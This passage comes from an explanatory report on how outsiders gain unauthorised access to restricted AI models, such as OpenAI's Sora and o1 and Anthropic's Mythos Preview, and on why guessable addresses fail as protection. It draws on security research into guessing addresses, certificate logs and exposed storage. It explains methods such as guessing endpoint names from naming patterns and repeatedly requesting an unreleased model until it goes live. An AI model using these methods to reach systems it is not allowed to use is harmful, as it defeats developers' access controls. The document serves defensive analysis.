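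The artists' page forwarded visitors' requests to OpenAI with a fixed credential, according to the developer Tibor Blaho's analysis of its code, reported in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Visitors therefore needed only the page's address, with no password or key. On OpenAI's server, their requests would have appeared to come from a single approved client whose traffic had suddenly increased.

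OpenAI blocked the access after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024). It did this by pausing Sora for all early testers, including those who had not joined the protest. Cancelling a single credential would have been narrower, but OpenAI may have feared that the artists had others. The company responded that participation was voluntary and that it asked testers only to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details. A confidentiality rule lets a company complain after a leak, but it does little to deter a tester who wants to be caught.

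The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites two anonymous people familiar with the incident. It reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions on an internal forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

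Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed the person was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The article does not explain how the hacker got in, so the case can't be assigned to any of the three routes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical programme at OpenAI, afterwards wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and he and the company disagree about why.

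The best-documented intrusion since May 2026 was by security researchers at the firm Hacktron. They wrote that on 25 July they had "chained two critical vulnerabilities to compromise multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts", as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The researchers used Anthropic's Claude for help. They also reached an internal code repository and then reported the flaws to OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, also reports that the repository was on GitHub.

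Hacktron took over employees' accounts by exploiting software, which gave the team an insider's access. This was not social engineering, because the team deceived nobody.

### The cases compared by missing check

| Missing check | Case | Accident or deliberate act | What an outsider needed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization for the named model | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Accident, which users exploited | The model's name | OpenAI fixed it after about two hours |
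| No authorization for the named model | Codex menu, 2026 | Probably an accident | An account that showed the menu | The names soon disappeared |
| Public by default | Anthropic's content store, 2026 | Accident | Knowledge of how to query the system | Anthropic closed it after Fortune's alert |
| Leaked credential | First xAI key, 2025 | Accident | A copy of the key | The code came down after at least 59 days |
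| Leaked credential | Second xAI key, 2025 | Accident | A copy of the key | The code came down, but the key still worked a day later |
| Leaked credential | Sora, 2024 | Deliberate, by invited testers | The address of the testers' page | OpenAI paused all testers after about three hours |
| Compromised staff accounts | Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026 | Deliberate, by researchers | Two software flaws | The researchers reported the flaws |
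| Unknown | OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Deliberate, by a hacker | Unknown | OpenAI told its staff, but not the public |

The Mythos Preview incident would count as missing authorization if the contractor only had to type in a name, and as leaked credentials if the contractor lent out a login.

Stricter logins would have helped in few of these cases. The people who reached o1 may all have been ordinary customers with genuine accounts, and the xAI keys were also genuine. A hardware security key protects a person who logs in through a browser, but not an API key pasted into a public file. For o1, OpenAI needed to check permissions for each model. Anthropic needed a content system that kept files private until somebody chose to publish them. xAI needed keys with narrower permissions and a quick way to cancel them.

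None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider deceiving an employee. The forum hacker may have done so, but the method is unknown. The lack of confirmed examples doesn't show that deception is rare. A stranger can see and report a changed web address or an exposed key, but an employee who helps an impostor may never find out, and the employer has little reason to announce it.

### Which intrusions become public

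This collection contains only cases that somebody chose to reveal. Users posted about o1 and the Codex menu because they were excited. The artists wanted an audience for their protest, and Hacktron, which sells security services, gains customers when its research makes the news. A spy would want to keep the access secret, since publicity would end it.

The public record can greatly overstate the share of intruders who are harmless. Suppose that in one year 100 hobbyists and 100 spies get into restricted models, half of the hobbyists boast about it, and the public learns of one spy in twenty. The record then holds 50 hobbyists and 5 spies, so a reader would conclude that about 91 percent of intruders are harmless, when the true figure is half. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but any large difference in how often the public learns about each group would cause the same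 kind of error.

Publicity also affects how long access lasts. The o1 and Sora episodes lasted two or three hours, partly because the people involved openly shared what they had found, including with OpenAI. The first xAI key stayed usable for about two months while hardly anyone knew of it. The short episodes therefore don't show that developers usually catch intruders within hours, because an intruder who keeps quiet doesn't alert the developer in the same way.

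The forum intrusion is the only case here in which the intruder did not seek attention and no outside researcher found the problem. The public learned of it in July 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff, and only because two people spoke to reporters anonymously. The executives' main reason for silence was that no customer or partner information had been taken. The same reason would apply to many intrusions into a restricted model, because someone who only sends prompts to the model takes nothing that belongs to a customer.

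Researchers' methods add another bias. GitGuardian scans code repositories, so it can find keys that employees leave there but not keys they paste into a private chat. Journalists also focus more on a famous developer than on the small firm that labels its data.

Criminals who sell stolen goods fall between hobbyists and spies in how visible they are, because they have to advertise. But a researcher who counts each advertisement as a separate intrusion might count the same theft twice. In September 2026 somebody offered code from the French AI company Mistral for sale, and Mistral denied that it had suffered a new breach. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code closely resembled material that had leaked in May, so both might have come from one theft.

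David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached Mythos Preview. The published cases probably don't help test this claim either, because they would look the same whether Chinese spies had breached the model and kept quiet or no spy had ever tried.

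## When an address can be guessed and when guessing is enough

The people who reached OpenAI's o1 by editing a web address already knew the model's name. An outsider who doesn't know the name has to guess it, and the time this takes depends on how many names are plausible. A correct guess gives access only if the server accepts the request. A developer can make names harder to guess, but this stops protecting a model once somebody leaks its name, while proper permission checks still block unauthorized requests.

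### How many guesses it takes

Suppose that N addresses fit what a guesser knows about a developer's naming habits, that k of them exist, and that each is equally likely to be real. The guesser tries G different candidates. The first misses with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, the second misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The product of these G fractions is the chance that every guess misses, and 1 minus that product is the chance of finding at least one real address. When that chance is small, it is roughly kG/N. If only one address is real, it is exactly G/N.

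Suppose outsiders have noticed that Tallowmere, the fictional developer of heron-2, builds each test address from one of 5 model families, one of 10 version numbers and one of 4 suffixes, which gives 5 × 10 × 4 = 200 candidates. If one is real, ten different guesses have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If three are real, multiplying that chance by three gives 15 percent, close to the exact figure of 14.3 percent for finding at least one. This approximation becomes inaccurate in longer searches. For 100 guesses it gives an impossible 150 percent, when the exact figure is 87.7 percent.

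Tallowmere could instead end each address with a random string of 128 bits, the equivalent of 128 coin flips. That allows 2^128 possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The table shows how long a guesser would need to try them all.

| Speed of guessing | 200 candidates | 2^128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One request a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes | About 6.5 × 10^32 years |
| 1,000 requests a second | 0.2 seconds | About 1.1 × 10^28 years |

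On average, finding a single address takes about half the time needed to try them all. Nobody finds a random address by guessing, because the search would take longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years. The faster guesser works 60,000 times as quickly as the slower one, but this hardly changes the result in either column. A developer who limits callers to one request a minute only makes an intruder wait an afternoon to find a patterned name.

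Treating all candidates as equally likely usually understates the danger, because anyone who has seen heron-2 will try heron-3 early. A leak that reveals the model's family cuts Tallowmere's 200 candidates to 40, and one that also reveals the suffix leaves 10. Fortune's report in March 2026 that Anthropic's drafts used the names "Mythos" and "Capybara" was a leak of this kind.

A long address can still be guessed if it isn't random. In 2010 AT&T's website for iPad owners put the 19- or 20-digit serial number of the owner's SIM card in the login page's address, and filled in the owner's email address to save typing. Daniel Spitler changed one digit and saw a stranger's email address. He and Andrew Auernheimer refined a program that tried other serial numbers, and it collected 114,000 email addresses between 5 and 8 June, according to the US appeals court opinion in *United States of America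 v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014).

If 114,000 valid serial numbers had been scattered evenly among all 19-digit numbers, a program making 1,000 guesses a second would have needed about 2,800 years on average to find the first. Spitler's program needed at most a few seconds for each, so the valid numbers must have been close together. Stepping from a known number to its neighbours, which the court called "guessing at random", is far more efficient than random guessing.

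### Why a correct guess may still fail

If the server checks access correctly, a stranger who guesses the address of heron-3, Tallowmere's unreleased model, still can't use it. A request without a credential fails authentication, and a request with an ordinary customer's key fails authorization. Both would fail even if Tallowmere published the address.

Now suppose the guesser works at Brackenhill, the invented firm whose staff rate heron-2's answers in a vendor environment. Whoever set up Brackenhill's account gave it permission to use every model in that environment, which was convenient when heron-2 was the only one. When Tallowmere adds heron-3 for a different team, every Brackenhill employee automatically gains permission to use it, though nobody has decided that they should. Their menu still shows only heron-2, but an employee who works out the new name can type it in, and the server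 will accept the request because the login and permission are both valid.

The same guess is therefore enough only for an insider. Tallowmere can prevent this by applying least privilege to model identifiers, which means listing each permitted model in Brackenhill's account so that a new model stays closed until somebody adds it.

Kyars reads the Mythos Preview case as a failure of permissions, in which a contractor's access covered the whole vendor environment or evaluation account. On this reading, the failure "was not that the string was guessable", because many internal names are. Kyars worked from press reports, and Anthropic has not confirmed the explanation. It does account for why fuller versions of the story include both a contractor's access and a guess, when either might have seemed enough.

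### The standard names for the flaw

Programmers make this mistake when they assume that visitors can reach a page only by following the links provided, so they check permissions at the start of the path but not on later pages. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses traces the flaw to that false assumption and lists it as CWE-425, "direct request". MITRE discourages the older term "forced browsing" because readers might take it to include attacks that work through a victim's browser. The catalogue classes the flaw as a form of missing authorization, which is the more useful description for a restricted model. Brackenhill's menu hides heron-3, but nothing checks whether someone who requests the model is allowed to use it.

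The wider category is broken access control, which covers any failure to keep users within their intended permissions. OWASP (2025), a software security nonprofit, ranked it first among the ten most serious risks to web applications, as it had in 2021. Companies gave OWASP test data on more than 2.8 million applications. On average, 3.73 percent of the applications tested had one or more of the category's 40 weaknesses.

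That percentage doesn't show how common guessable addresses are, since CWE-425 is only one of the 40 weaknesses in the category. It may also be too low, because OWASP acknowledges that its data mostly reflect what automated tools can test, and a tool that finds an open page can't easily determine whether the owner meant it to be open. The category ranks first even though cryptographic failures, which rank fourth, turned up in more applications (3.80 percent), because OWASP also weighs how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much harm it does.

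*Access Controls*, the research institute RAND's guidance on securing AI systems, repeats OWASP's advice to make sure that nobody can use an identifier to reach something "even if guessed". A developer who follows this advice assumes that someone will guess the identifier.

### Links that grant access by themselves

Some systems deliberately use an address as a credential, so the server admits anyone who knows it without any other check. Tennison calls such an address a capability URL in *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Password-reset links are the most familiar example, and Google Calendar's private addresses and GitHub's "secret" code snippets work the same way.

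Granting access to anyone who has the link is a sound design for some purposes. People who have forgotten their passwords can't log in to ask for new ones. Few people want to create an account to answer a one-question poll, and someone arranging a meeting between several organisations may want each recipient to forward the poll to colleagues.

The link must be hard to guess, and Tennison recommends a securely generated random value of at least 120 bits. A number that goes up by one for each new link is useless, because anyone who sees one link can work out the others. UUIDs, the long identifiers that many programs use to label things, can look hard to guess even when they aren't. Tennison accepts version 4, which is almost entirely random, but warns that the other versions are too predictable.

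Suppose a service has a billion live links, each with 120 bits of randomness, and an intruder makes 1,000 guesses a second for a year, or about 3.2 × 10^10 guesses. Under the guessing formula, the chance of hitting even one link is about 2 in 10^17, so the practical danger is that a link leaks.

Browsers and servers protect addresses less carefully than passwords. The browser displays the address where someone can read it over the user's shoulder, and saves it in the history, which it may copy to other devices. Servers log addresses in plain text. If the page loads an image or a script from another site, that site may receive the address. Several browsers send the addresses people visit to a central server to check for phishing. A user can paste a link into a search box by mistake, and search engines may list the supposedly private page.

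A leaked link is harmful only while it works, so making it expire limits the harm. A password-reset link, for example, can stop working after one use or after 15 minutes. Tennison considers such a time limit good enough in many situations, but warns that a determined attacker could intercept the link and use it in time if the account were valuable enough.

The owner also needs a way to cancel a link early. If twenty people share one link, cancelling it shuts out all of them, and the owner can't tell from the logs who passed it on. Giving each person a separate link solves both problems but takes more administration.

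The W3C's advisers disagreed about how far to encourage capability URLs. W3C's *capability urls*, the first public draft, warned that addresses "cannot generally be kept secret". In *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, Mendelsohn (2014) argued that even this draft was too favourable to them. He accepted that the risk is sometimes reasonable, but thought it a mistake to encourage such links on a web that was not designed to keep addresses secret. The later version credits Mendelsohn for suggesting changes and concedes that capability URLs will not be secure enough for some applications.

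A link without a login is surely a poor way to give access to a restricted model. Approved customers already have accounts, so it saves them little effort. It is also easy to forward, which is useful for a meeting poll but is what the model's developer is trying to prevent. When artists opened a page for Sora in 2024, anyone who learned its address could use the model. Sending approved users a short-lived link to a registration page is more defensible, provided that registration separately checks who they are.

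### Whether a hidden address is worth having

The classic argument against relying on hidden locations comes from military cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can quickly replace a captured key, but not a whole system that every signals officer knows.

An endpoint's address is more like part of the system than like a secret key. It appears in documentation, customers' code, vendors' files and the browser history of everyone who has used it. Changing it breaks the programs that depend on it. The developer can't know who has learned it, and an employee who shares a screenshot showing it may not think of it as secret. Kyars applies this point to AI companies, arguing that control over who can discover, reach and use a dangerous model has to rest on "authorization, not obscurity".

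People who defend obscurity usually reply that they want it as an extra layer of security. They argue that a hidden address takes little effort to set up, delays intruders, and forces them to make wrong guesses that the defender can see.

A name that follows a pattern delays a guesser only briefly. At one request a minute, trying all 200 of Tallowmere's candidate names takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the published account of Mythos Preview is right, the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, so any delay lasted hours at most. A random name takes much longer to guess, but it gives no protection once it leaks.

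A better argument for hiding the name is that it forces a guesser to make wrong requests, which a security team can notice. Someone working through 200 names will make about 100 wrong requests on average, whereas an honest user who mistypes a name makes one or two. Suppose Tallowmere's security team gets an alert when one account has had 20 names refused. The guesser has a 10 percent chance of finding the single real address within 20 tries, so the alert comes first 90 percent of the time.

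That advantage shrinks as the guesser learns more. If leaks have cut the candidates to 10, the guesser can make at most 9 mistakes and the alert never goes off. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch only half of these guessers, and honest mistakes would trigger more alerts. An intruder with several accounts can also divide the guesses among them. The alert therefore works worst against an insider who knows the naming pattern. It works best against strangers, who would often fail anyway because they have no login.

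Detecting this kind of probing also depends on somebody responding to the logs. OWASP describes good logging without alerts as "of minimal value in identifying security incidents". A company that records every refused name but never looks at the records can reconstruct an intrusion afterwards, but it won't notice the probing as it happens.

Unpredictable names and alerts for refused addresses are worth adding once proper authorization is in place, but they don't justify postponing it. A developer can test whether it is relying on authorization or on unpredictable names by asking what would happen if someone published the full list of addresses.

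### Guessing an address under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It has been unclear for years whether this covers guessing an address. Errata Security's *you are committing crime right now* (2012) describes a hypothetical reader who changes the number at the end of an article's address and finds a company's earnings announcement, uploaded a day early but not yet linked from anywhere. The reader could use it to make a fortune in the stock market. According to the post, it is hard to say whether the reader or the company is at fault.

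The AT&T case might have settled this. A New Jersey jury convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to violate the CFAA and of identity fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. But in April 2014 the appeals court vacated the conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong state. Auernheimer had been in Arkansas, Spitler in California, and the servers in Texas and Georgia.

The court therefore never decided whether the guessing was a crime. Chagares observed in a footnote that prosecutors had offered no evidence that the program breached "any password gate or other code-based barrier". He also noted that AT&T had published the information unintentionally. The footnote concerned New Jersey's computer crime statute, and it is not binding because the court said it did not need to resolve the point.

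Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that visits like Spitler's are lawful. He had argued Auernheimer's appeal, so he was defending a position he had taken for a client. In his view, the web is open by default because a web server sends pages to anyone who requests them, and an owner who wants to keep people out must require authentication. He considers hidden addresses and terms of use only "speed bumps", but he compares guessing somebody's password to picking a lock.

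Kerr adds that courts could not draw a workable line between easy and hard addresses, because computers find even complicated ones easily. Computers could easily find AT&T's serial numbers, but not a random 128-bit string. Such a string works like a password, and a court could reasonably ask why the law should protect it when the user types it into a login box but not when it is part of an address. Still, Kerr's rule is clear, because ordinary people can tell whether they have got past a login more easily than they can estimate randomness.

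Nathan Van Buren had permission to use a government database but broke the rules of his job by using it for personal reasons. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA. Kerr (2021) writes in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* that the Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular part of it. The Court rejected the government's reading, which would have let limits in private agreements define the crime, according to a Congressional Research Service summary.

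The Court did not fully define a closed gate. Kerr points to one footnote that links the test to authentication, a reading that would favour people who guess addresses that need no login. Another footnote leaves open whether contracts and policies can also close a gate. American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* finds the same uncertainty about terms of service and letters telling someone to stay away. Its author nevertheless expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly.

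In a pending Florida case, prosecutors accuse the journalist Timothy Burke of using other people's credentials to find and record unaired Fox News footage. Keys (2026) reports in *Fox News leaker seeks permanent end to wiretap case* that Burke admits using a password, but his lawyers say the video feeds themselves were open to anyone who could guess their address, like an unlisted YouTube video. They had earlier argued that he learned the address through a publicly posted "demo" login (Reason, 2024).

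*Ex-Deadspin editor Tim Burke loses bid to have criminal case dismissed* (Keys, 2025) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the indictment in April 2025. That September she threw out the wiretapping counts, ruling that the government had to show that exceptions in the wiretap law did not apply. One exception covers communications "readily accessible to the general public". The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that prosecutors obtained a new indictment on 8 October 2026, alleging that the system was not configured to make the feeds accessible in that way. The hacking counts have stood throughout, and the trial is due to start on 7 December 2026. Because Burke used a password, a conviction would not show that guessing an address is illegal by itself.

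Someone who borrows a contractor's login to reach a restricted model resembles Burke more than Auernheimer. The Brackenhill employee who types in heron-3 with a valid login is harder to classify. A contract may have forbidden the request, but the server allowed it, and the Supreme Court has not said whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized. A developer that leaves out the authorization check may therefore weaken its legal case against the intruder as well as its security.

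## Server logs and internet-wide measurements of address guessing

The best-documented case of guessing an address from a naming pattern occurred on 26 November 2025, when the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces official economic forecasts, uploaded its latest forecast about an hour before the Chancellor of the Exchequer presented the Budget. It revealed Budget measures that could move financial markets. The OBR meant to keep the forecast hidden until the Chancellor had finished speaking, but its address contained the usual title followed by the month and year. Journalists guessed the address from those of earlier forecasts, according to the BBC.

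### A forecast that outsiders requested before it existed

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later examined the server logs. Its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook*, appeared on 9 February 2026 alongside HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review*. The first failed request for the file came at 15:22 on 25 November, about 20 hours before the upload. Between then and the upload, 534 failed requests came from ten IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet).

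Of these requests, 520 had the same unusual browser signature, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. They came from four IP addresses at one internet provider, at intervals of 60 to 90 seconds. They stopped for about five hours overnight and almost four hours in the morning. The NCSC concluded that a program had very probably made them. The first full download, at 11:35:17, went to one of the four addresses.

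Whoever ran the program had already guessed the right address and was waiting for the file to appear. The guessing formula counts distinct addresses, so all 520 requests amount to a single guess. A limit of one request a minute would hardly have slowed the program.

Someone who works out the name of an unreleased model can wait for it in the same way, for example by requesting heron-3 every minute until Tallowmere switches it on. This could explain how the Discord group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, though none of the main accounts mentions the group doing this.

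The logs identify connections but not the people behind them, since one person can use several IP addresses and anyone can change a browser signature. Six other IP addresses also requested the forecast before it existed, so more than one person probably made the same guess. The NCSC found no evidence of hostile hacking or of help from anyone working for the OBR.

### From 43 downloads to 24,701

The OBR (2025) published the results of a rapid first investigation on 1 December. The investigators had counted 43 successful requests before the web developer renamed the file at 12:07. The NCSC counted at least 24,701 downloads, or 574 for each one in the first count. (Its published subtotals come to 24,541, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

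The first count was so low because the investigators lacked the logs from Cloudflare, the company that had delivered most of the copies. The OBR's website was hosted by WP Engine, which used Cloudflare to store copies of web pages on servers around the world. Once a Cloudflare server had a copy of the forecast, it could give that copy to later visitors without contacting the OBR's site. The OBR had no contract with Cloudflare, so it had to request the logs through WP Engine, and they did not arrive in time for the first investigation.

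A developer that offers a restricted model through a vendor or a cloud company could similarly find few signs of an intrusion in its own logs, even if another company recorded the intrusion in full.

The number of downloads also differs from the number of readers. The NCSC counted distinct combinations of IP address and browser signature, and estimated that at least about 14,110 people had opened the file by the end of the Chancellor's speech. It acknowledged that this method counts a person with two devices twice and an office full of identical computers once. Only 13 downloads had occurred by 11:41, when Reuters published the first figures from the forecast, so most readers came after the news broke and didn't have to guess the address.

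Downloads continued after the file was taken down because Cloudflare's servers still had copies. The OBR turned on password protection for its site at 12:00:54, but visitors could still get the file. After the developer renamed it, the original site refused every request, but Cloudflare's servers delivered another 1,869 full copies, the last at 16:16:20. A direct Cloudflare customer could have deleted all the copies from Cloudflare's control panel, but the OBR could only use WP Engine's, which did not clear them worldwide. A hosted AI model generates each answer anew, so such delays matter more for leaked documents, such as Anthropic's drafts, than for access to a model.

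### Why the OBR thought the file was safe

The OBR's staff knew that outsiders could guess the address. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the December investigation's finding that they relied on WordPress, their publishing software, to block such attempts. WordPress requires a login for unpublished pages, but the OBR had added a plug-in for managing downloads, and somebody had turned on an option that let readers open PDFs in their browsers. This gave each file a direct address that needed no login. The plug-in's documentation warned that the option exposed the real address.

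The fault was therefore a missing authorization check that the staff believed was in place. They would probably have said that nothing would happen if a list of all their addresses became public. To discover the mistake, they needed to request an unpublished file from outside without logging in.

The same fault had exposed the previous forecast in March 2025. Outsiders made 16 successful requests for it before the Chancellor finished the Spring Statement, though the first investigation had found only one. Three of the requests came from WhatsApp generating previews of the link, so somebody had probably shared it in messages.

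The NCSC could not check earlier forecasts because no logs older than 12 months were available. The plug-in was in place by January 2023, but nobody knows when the OBR turned on the faulty option, so the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 may have been open too. The NCSC recommended publishing future forecasts on GOV.UK, the government's main website. As an interim measure, the OBR uses both GOV.UK and its own site, according to OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026).

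### Names that certificates make public

The OBR's logs cover one address at one organisation. Researchers have measured address guessing across the internet, often by setting up decoys and recording who visits them. Some visitors don't need to guess, because the owner of a new server usually publishes its name without meaning to.

A web server needs a certificate, which proves to browsers that it belongs to the site it claims to be. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in public logs, so that site owners can spot certificates that somebody obtained in their name. Each entry includes the server's name. A developer who gets a certificate for a secret test server may therefore announce it to anyone who reads the logs. Each renewal publishes the name again, which also tells readers that somebody still maintains the site, as APNIC's *Certifiably vulnerable*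 (2023) points out. (APNIC allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, tested whether strangers read public certificate logs. They created 11 server names, each with 12 random characters to make it unguessable, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Strangers' computers looked up the names within 73 seconds to about three minutes. Attempts to open the sites began after about one to two hours for nine of the names and after more than a week for the other two. One visitor also probed the researchers' machines for 30 network services, probably with hostile intent.

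*Uninvited Guests*, by Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis, describes a much larger version of this experiment, run between November 2021 and January 2022. The researchers obtained 4,657 certificates for domain names that each had a random part, and received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 IP addresses. The first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate on average, and the fastest came after 12 seconds.

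Many of these visitors were probably not attackers. The largest group visited only names that resembled well-known brands, as a security company looking for phishing sites would, and only 4.5 percent of all the IP addresses appeared on blocklists. But Kondracki and colleagues grouped the visitors by the files they requested and found 105 campaigns that were trying to steal data, identify software or exploit flaws.

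Some bots go straight to a site's IP address, which a program can find by trying the possible numbers in turn, so they don't need to guess a name or read certificate logs. APNIC's *Good Bot, Bad Bot*, a set of conference slides, describes 100 newly registered, unadvertised sites that received 26.4 million requests in seven months. Of the bots, 44 percent went straight to the IP address and only 26 percent asked for a site by name.

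A certificate reveals only the server's name. If Tallowmere obtains one for a server called heron-3, the model's name appears in public certificate logs within minutes. The logs would not include a random string later in the address or a model identifier inside a request. Tallowmere could also use a wildcard certificate, which covers every server under a domain without listing them.

Certificate logs also help people guess names that aren't in them. Scheitle and colleagues attached the labels that server owners use most often to known domains, which gave 210.7 million new names. Some domains respond to any name, so the researchers repeated the test with random labels and subtracted those responses. That left 18.8 million names that existed, or about 9 percent of the guesses. This short list of labels in common use was much more useful than the list of 101,000 that came with a popular guessing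 tool, only 16 of which appeared in any logged certificate.

### Guessing the names of storage areas

Companies keep many of their files in "buckets", storage areas rented from a cloud provider. On Amazon's S3 service, the customer gives each bucket a unique name, which becomes part of its address. Anyone can send a request to that address, and the customer's permission settings determine whether they get a list of files or a refusal.

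Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, collected 8.78 million possible names for Amazon storage buckets. They generated most of these from short combinations of characters and altered English words, and took the rest from web pages and records of internet traffic. Real buckets had 240,461 of the names, and 34,145 of those buckets (14.2 percent) let anyone list their contents. Strangers could also add files to 6,599 of them. Amazon's service returned different error codes for private buckets and unused names, which made the search easier.

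In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) noticed that people choose bucket names much as they choose passwords. They trained methods from password-guessing research on real bucket names that had leaked through public code and internet traffic. The five most common patterns accounted for 60 percent of the names.

In theory, names are much faster to guess if the guesser knows the patterns they follow. Cable and colleagues calculated that guessing the easier half of the names would take 353 years without the patterns and four minutes with them, not counting the time requests take to travel over the network. At 1,000 requests a second, a typical name would take about three years to guess without the patterns (about 10^11 guesses) and about ten seconds with them (about 10^4 guesses).

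The gain in practice was smaller because many names also contain a random part. The best of the five methods guessed correctly about 2 percent of the time. It still found 2.4 times as many misconfigured buckets as Continella's method, which mostly succeeded with names of three or four characters.

One of the five methods was a small neural language model that predicted each name one character at a time. Its guesses were right 1.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than those of a simpler method that counted how people combine words. It took about 14 times as long as the fastest method to find each real name. The researchers inferred that it had learned all the patterns it could within the first ten rounds of training.

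This test predates recent large language models. A current model was trained on far more code and documentation, and it might infer a developer's naming habits from a few examples, where the older one needed a large collection of names. That could leave fewer wrong guesses for a defender to notice.

Buckets that exposed sensitive files or had dangerous settings were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. Some owners may trust an obscure name and neglect the permissions, but Cable and colleagues did not test this.

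The researchers also set up 35 vulnerable buckets as decoys. Strangers began to visit within 24 hours, but Amazon took four months to warn the researchers that the buckets were open. Researchers in California later repeated the exercise with hundreds of decoys. Visitors found these by guessing their exact names rather than by coming across links, according to APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024). According to a thesis with the same title, visitors preferred names that seemed to belong to organisations, especially technology companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws. Some visitors were probably hoping for a reward. Many AI companies also invite such reports, so guessers are likely to try their names early.

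### Short links and private links

Link-shortening services replace a long address with a few characters, often random ones. In *Gone in Six Characters*, Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016) requested 100 million random six-character links from one such service, bit.ly, and found that 42 percent were real. The service had used so many of the possible combinations that a guesser needed only two or three tries to find a real link, even though the characters looked unpredictable. The researchers estimated that trying every bit.ly link would cost about $36,700 in rented computing.

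Some of the links led to files on Microsoft's OneDrive that people had meant to share with a few colleagues. Others led to Google Maps directions, including trips between people's homes and medical clinics. Google lengthened its new map links from 5 characters to 11 or 12 within a week of hearing from the researchers. Microsoft replied that sharing by short link "appears by design". It removed the option the following March, but said the research had played no part in the decision. If bit.ly had used ten characters for the same number of links, each correct guess would have taken about 35 million tries.

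Ten years later, many companies still send private links that strangers can guess. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied links that companies text to customers, such as links to insurance quotes. They collected 322,949 links from websites that display text messages sent to disposable phone numbers, and found 177 services whose links exposed personal data. At 172 of these, the link contained a token, a string that identified the customer, and at 125 services the token had fewer than 64 bits of randomness.

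The researchers then changed each service's token by hand, up to ten times, and reached another customer's data at 13 services. One was a car transport company that numbered its quotes in order, so adding one to the number brought up the next customer's quote. At iHire, a job site, the second change opened a stranger's account. iHire has since fixed the fault.

The sample probably contains more than 13 guessable services, since a real attacker wouldn't stop after ten tries, but it may well contain fewer than 125. Danish and colleagues estimated each token's randomness from its length and the characters it used, and for ethical reasons did not measure how many of the possible tokens were in use. The sample consists of services that already exposed data to anyone with the link, so the results don't apply to web services in general.

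Danish and colleagues recommend at least 64 bits of randomness, while the W3C's guidance is to use 120. The difference matters for a very large service. In the earlier example of a billion live links and 1,000 guesses a second, an intruder would guess correctly once or twice a year on average with 64-bit tokens, and practically never with 120-bit tokens.

### What makes guessing cheap

Four of the studies counted their guesses similarly enough for a rough comparison. A correct guess means only that the address existed, and most of these addresses were private or harmless.

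| Study | What the researchers guessed | Guesses | Correct | Guesses for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiev and Shmatikov | Random six-character links | 100 million | 42.2 million | 2.4 |
| Scheitle and colleagues | Server names built from common labels | 210.7 million | 18.8 million | 11 |
| Cable and colleagues, best method | Bucket names built from learned patterns | 14.7 million | 286,610 | 51 |
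| Continella and colleagues, generated names only | Bucket names built from short combinations and altered words | 8.6 million | 132,686 | 65 |

The random links were the easiest to guess because so many of them were in use. Someone looking for a single hidden address, such as heron-3's, doesn't have that advantage and has to rely on the address's pattern. The OBR's case is an extreme example, because anyone who had seen the previous forecast's address could guess the next one on the first attempt.

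A university research group had the resources to run all these searches, and an intruder interested in one company would need far fewer requests. Developers can therefore expect strangers to find a patterned or published name soon after it goes live, and sometimes to be checking for it before then.

### Why outsiders can't count exposed AI models

None of these studies measured how many restricted AI models are open to people who guess their names, so their percentages would be misleading as estimates. Continella's 14.2 percent, for example, includes buckets that their owners deliberately made public, such as those that store images for websites. The study's sample also covers a wide range of customers, while a few large companies run most restricted models and probably protect them more carefully than the average customer protects a bucket.

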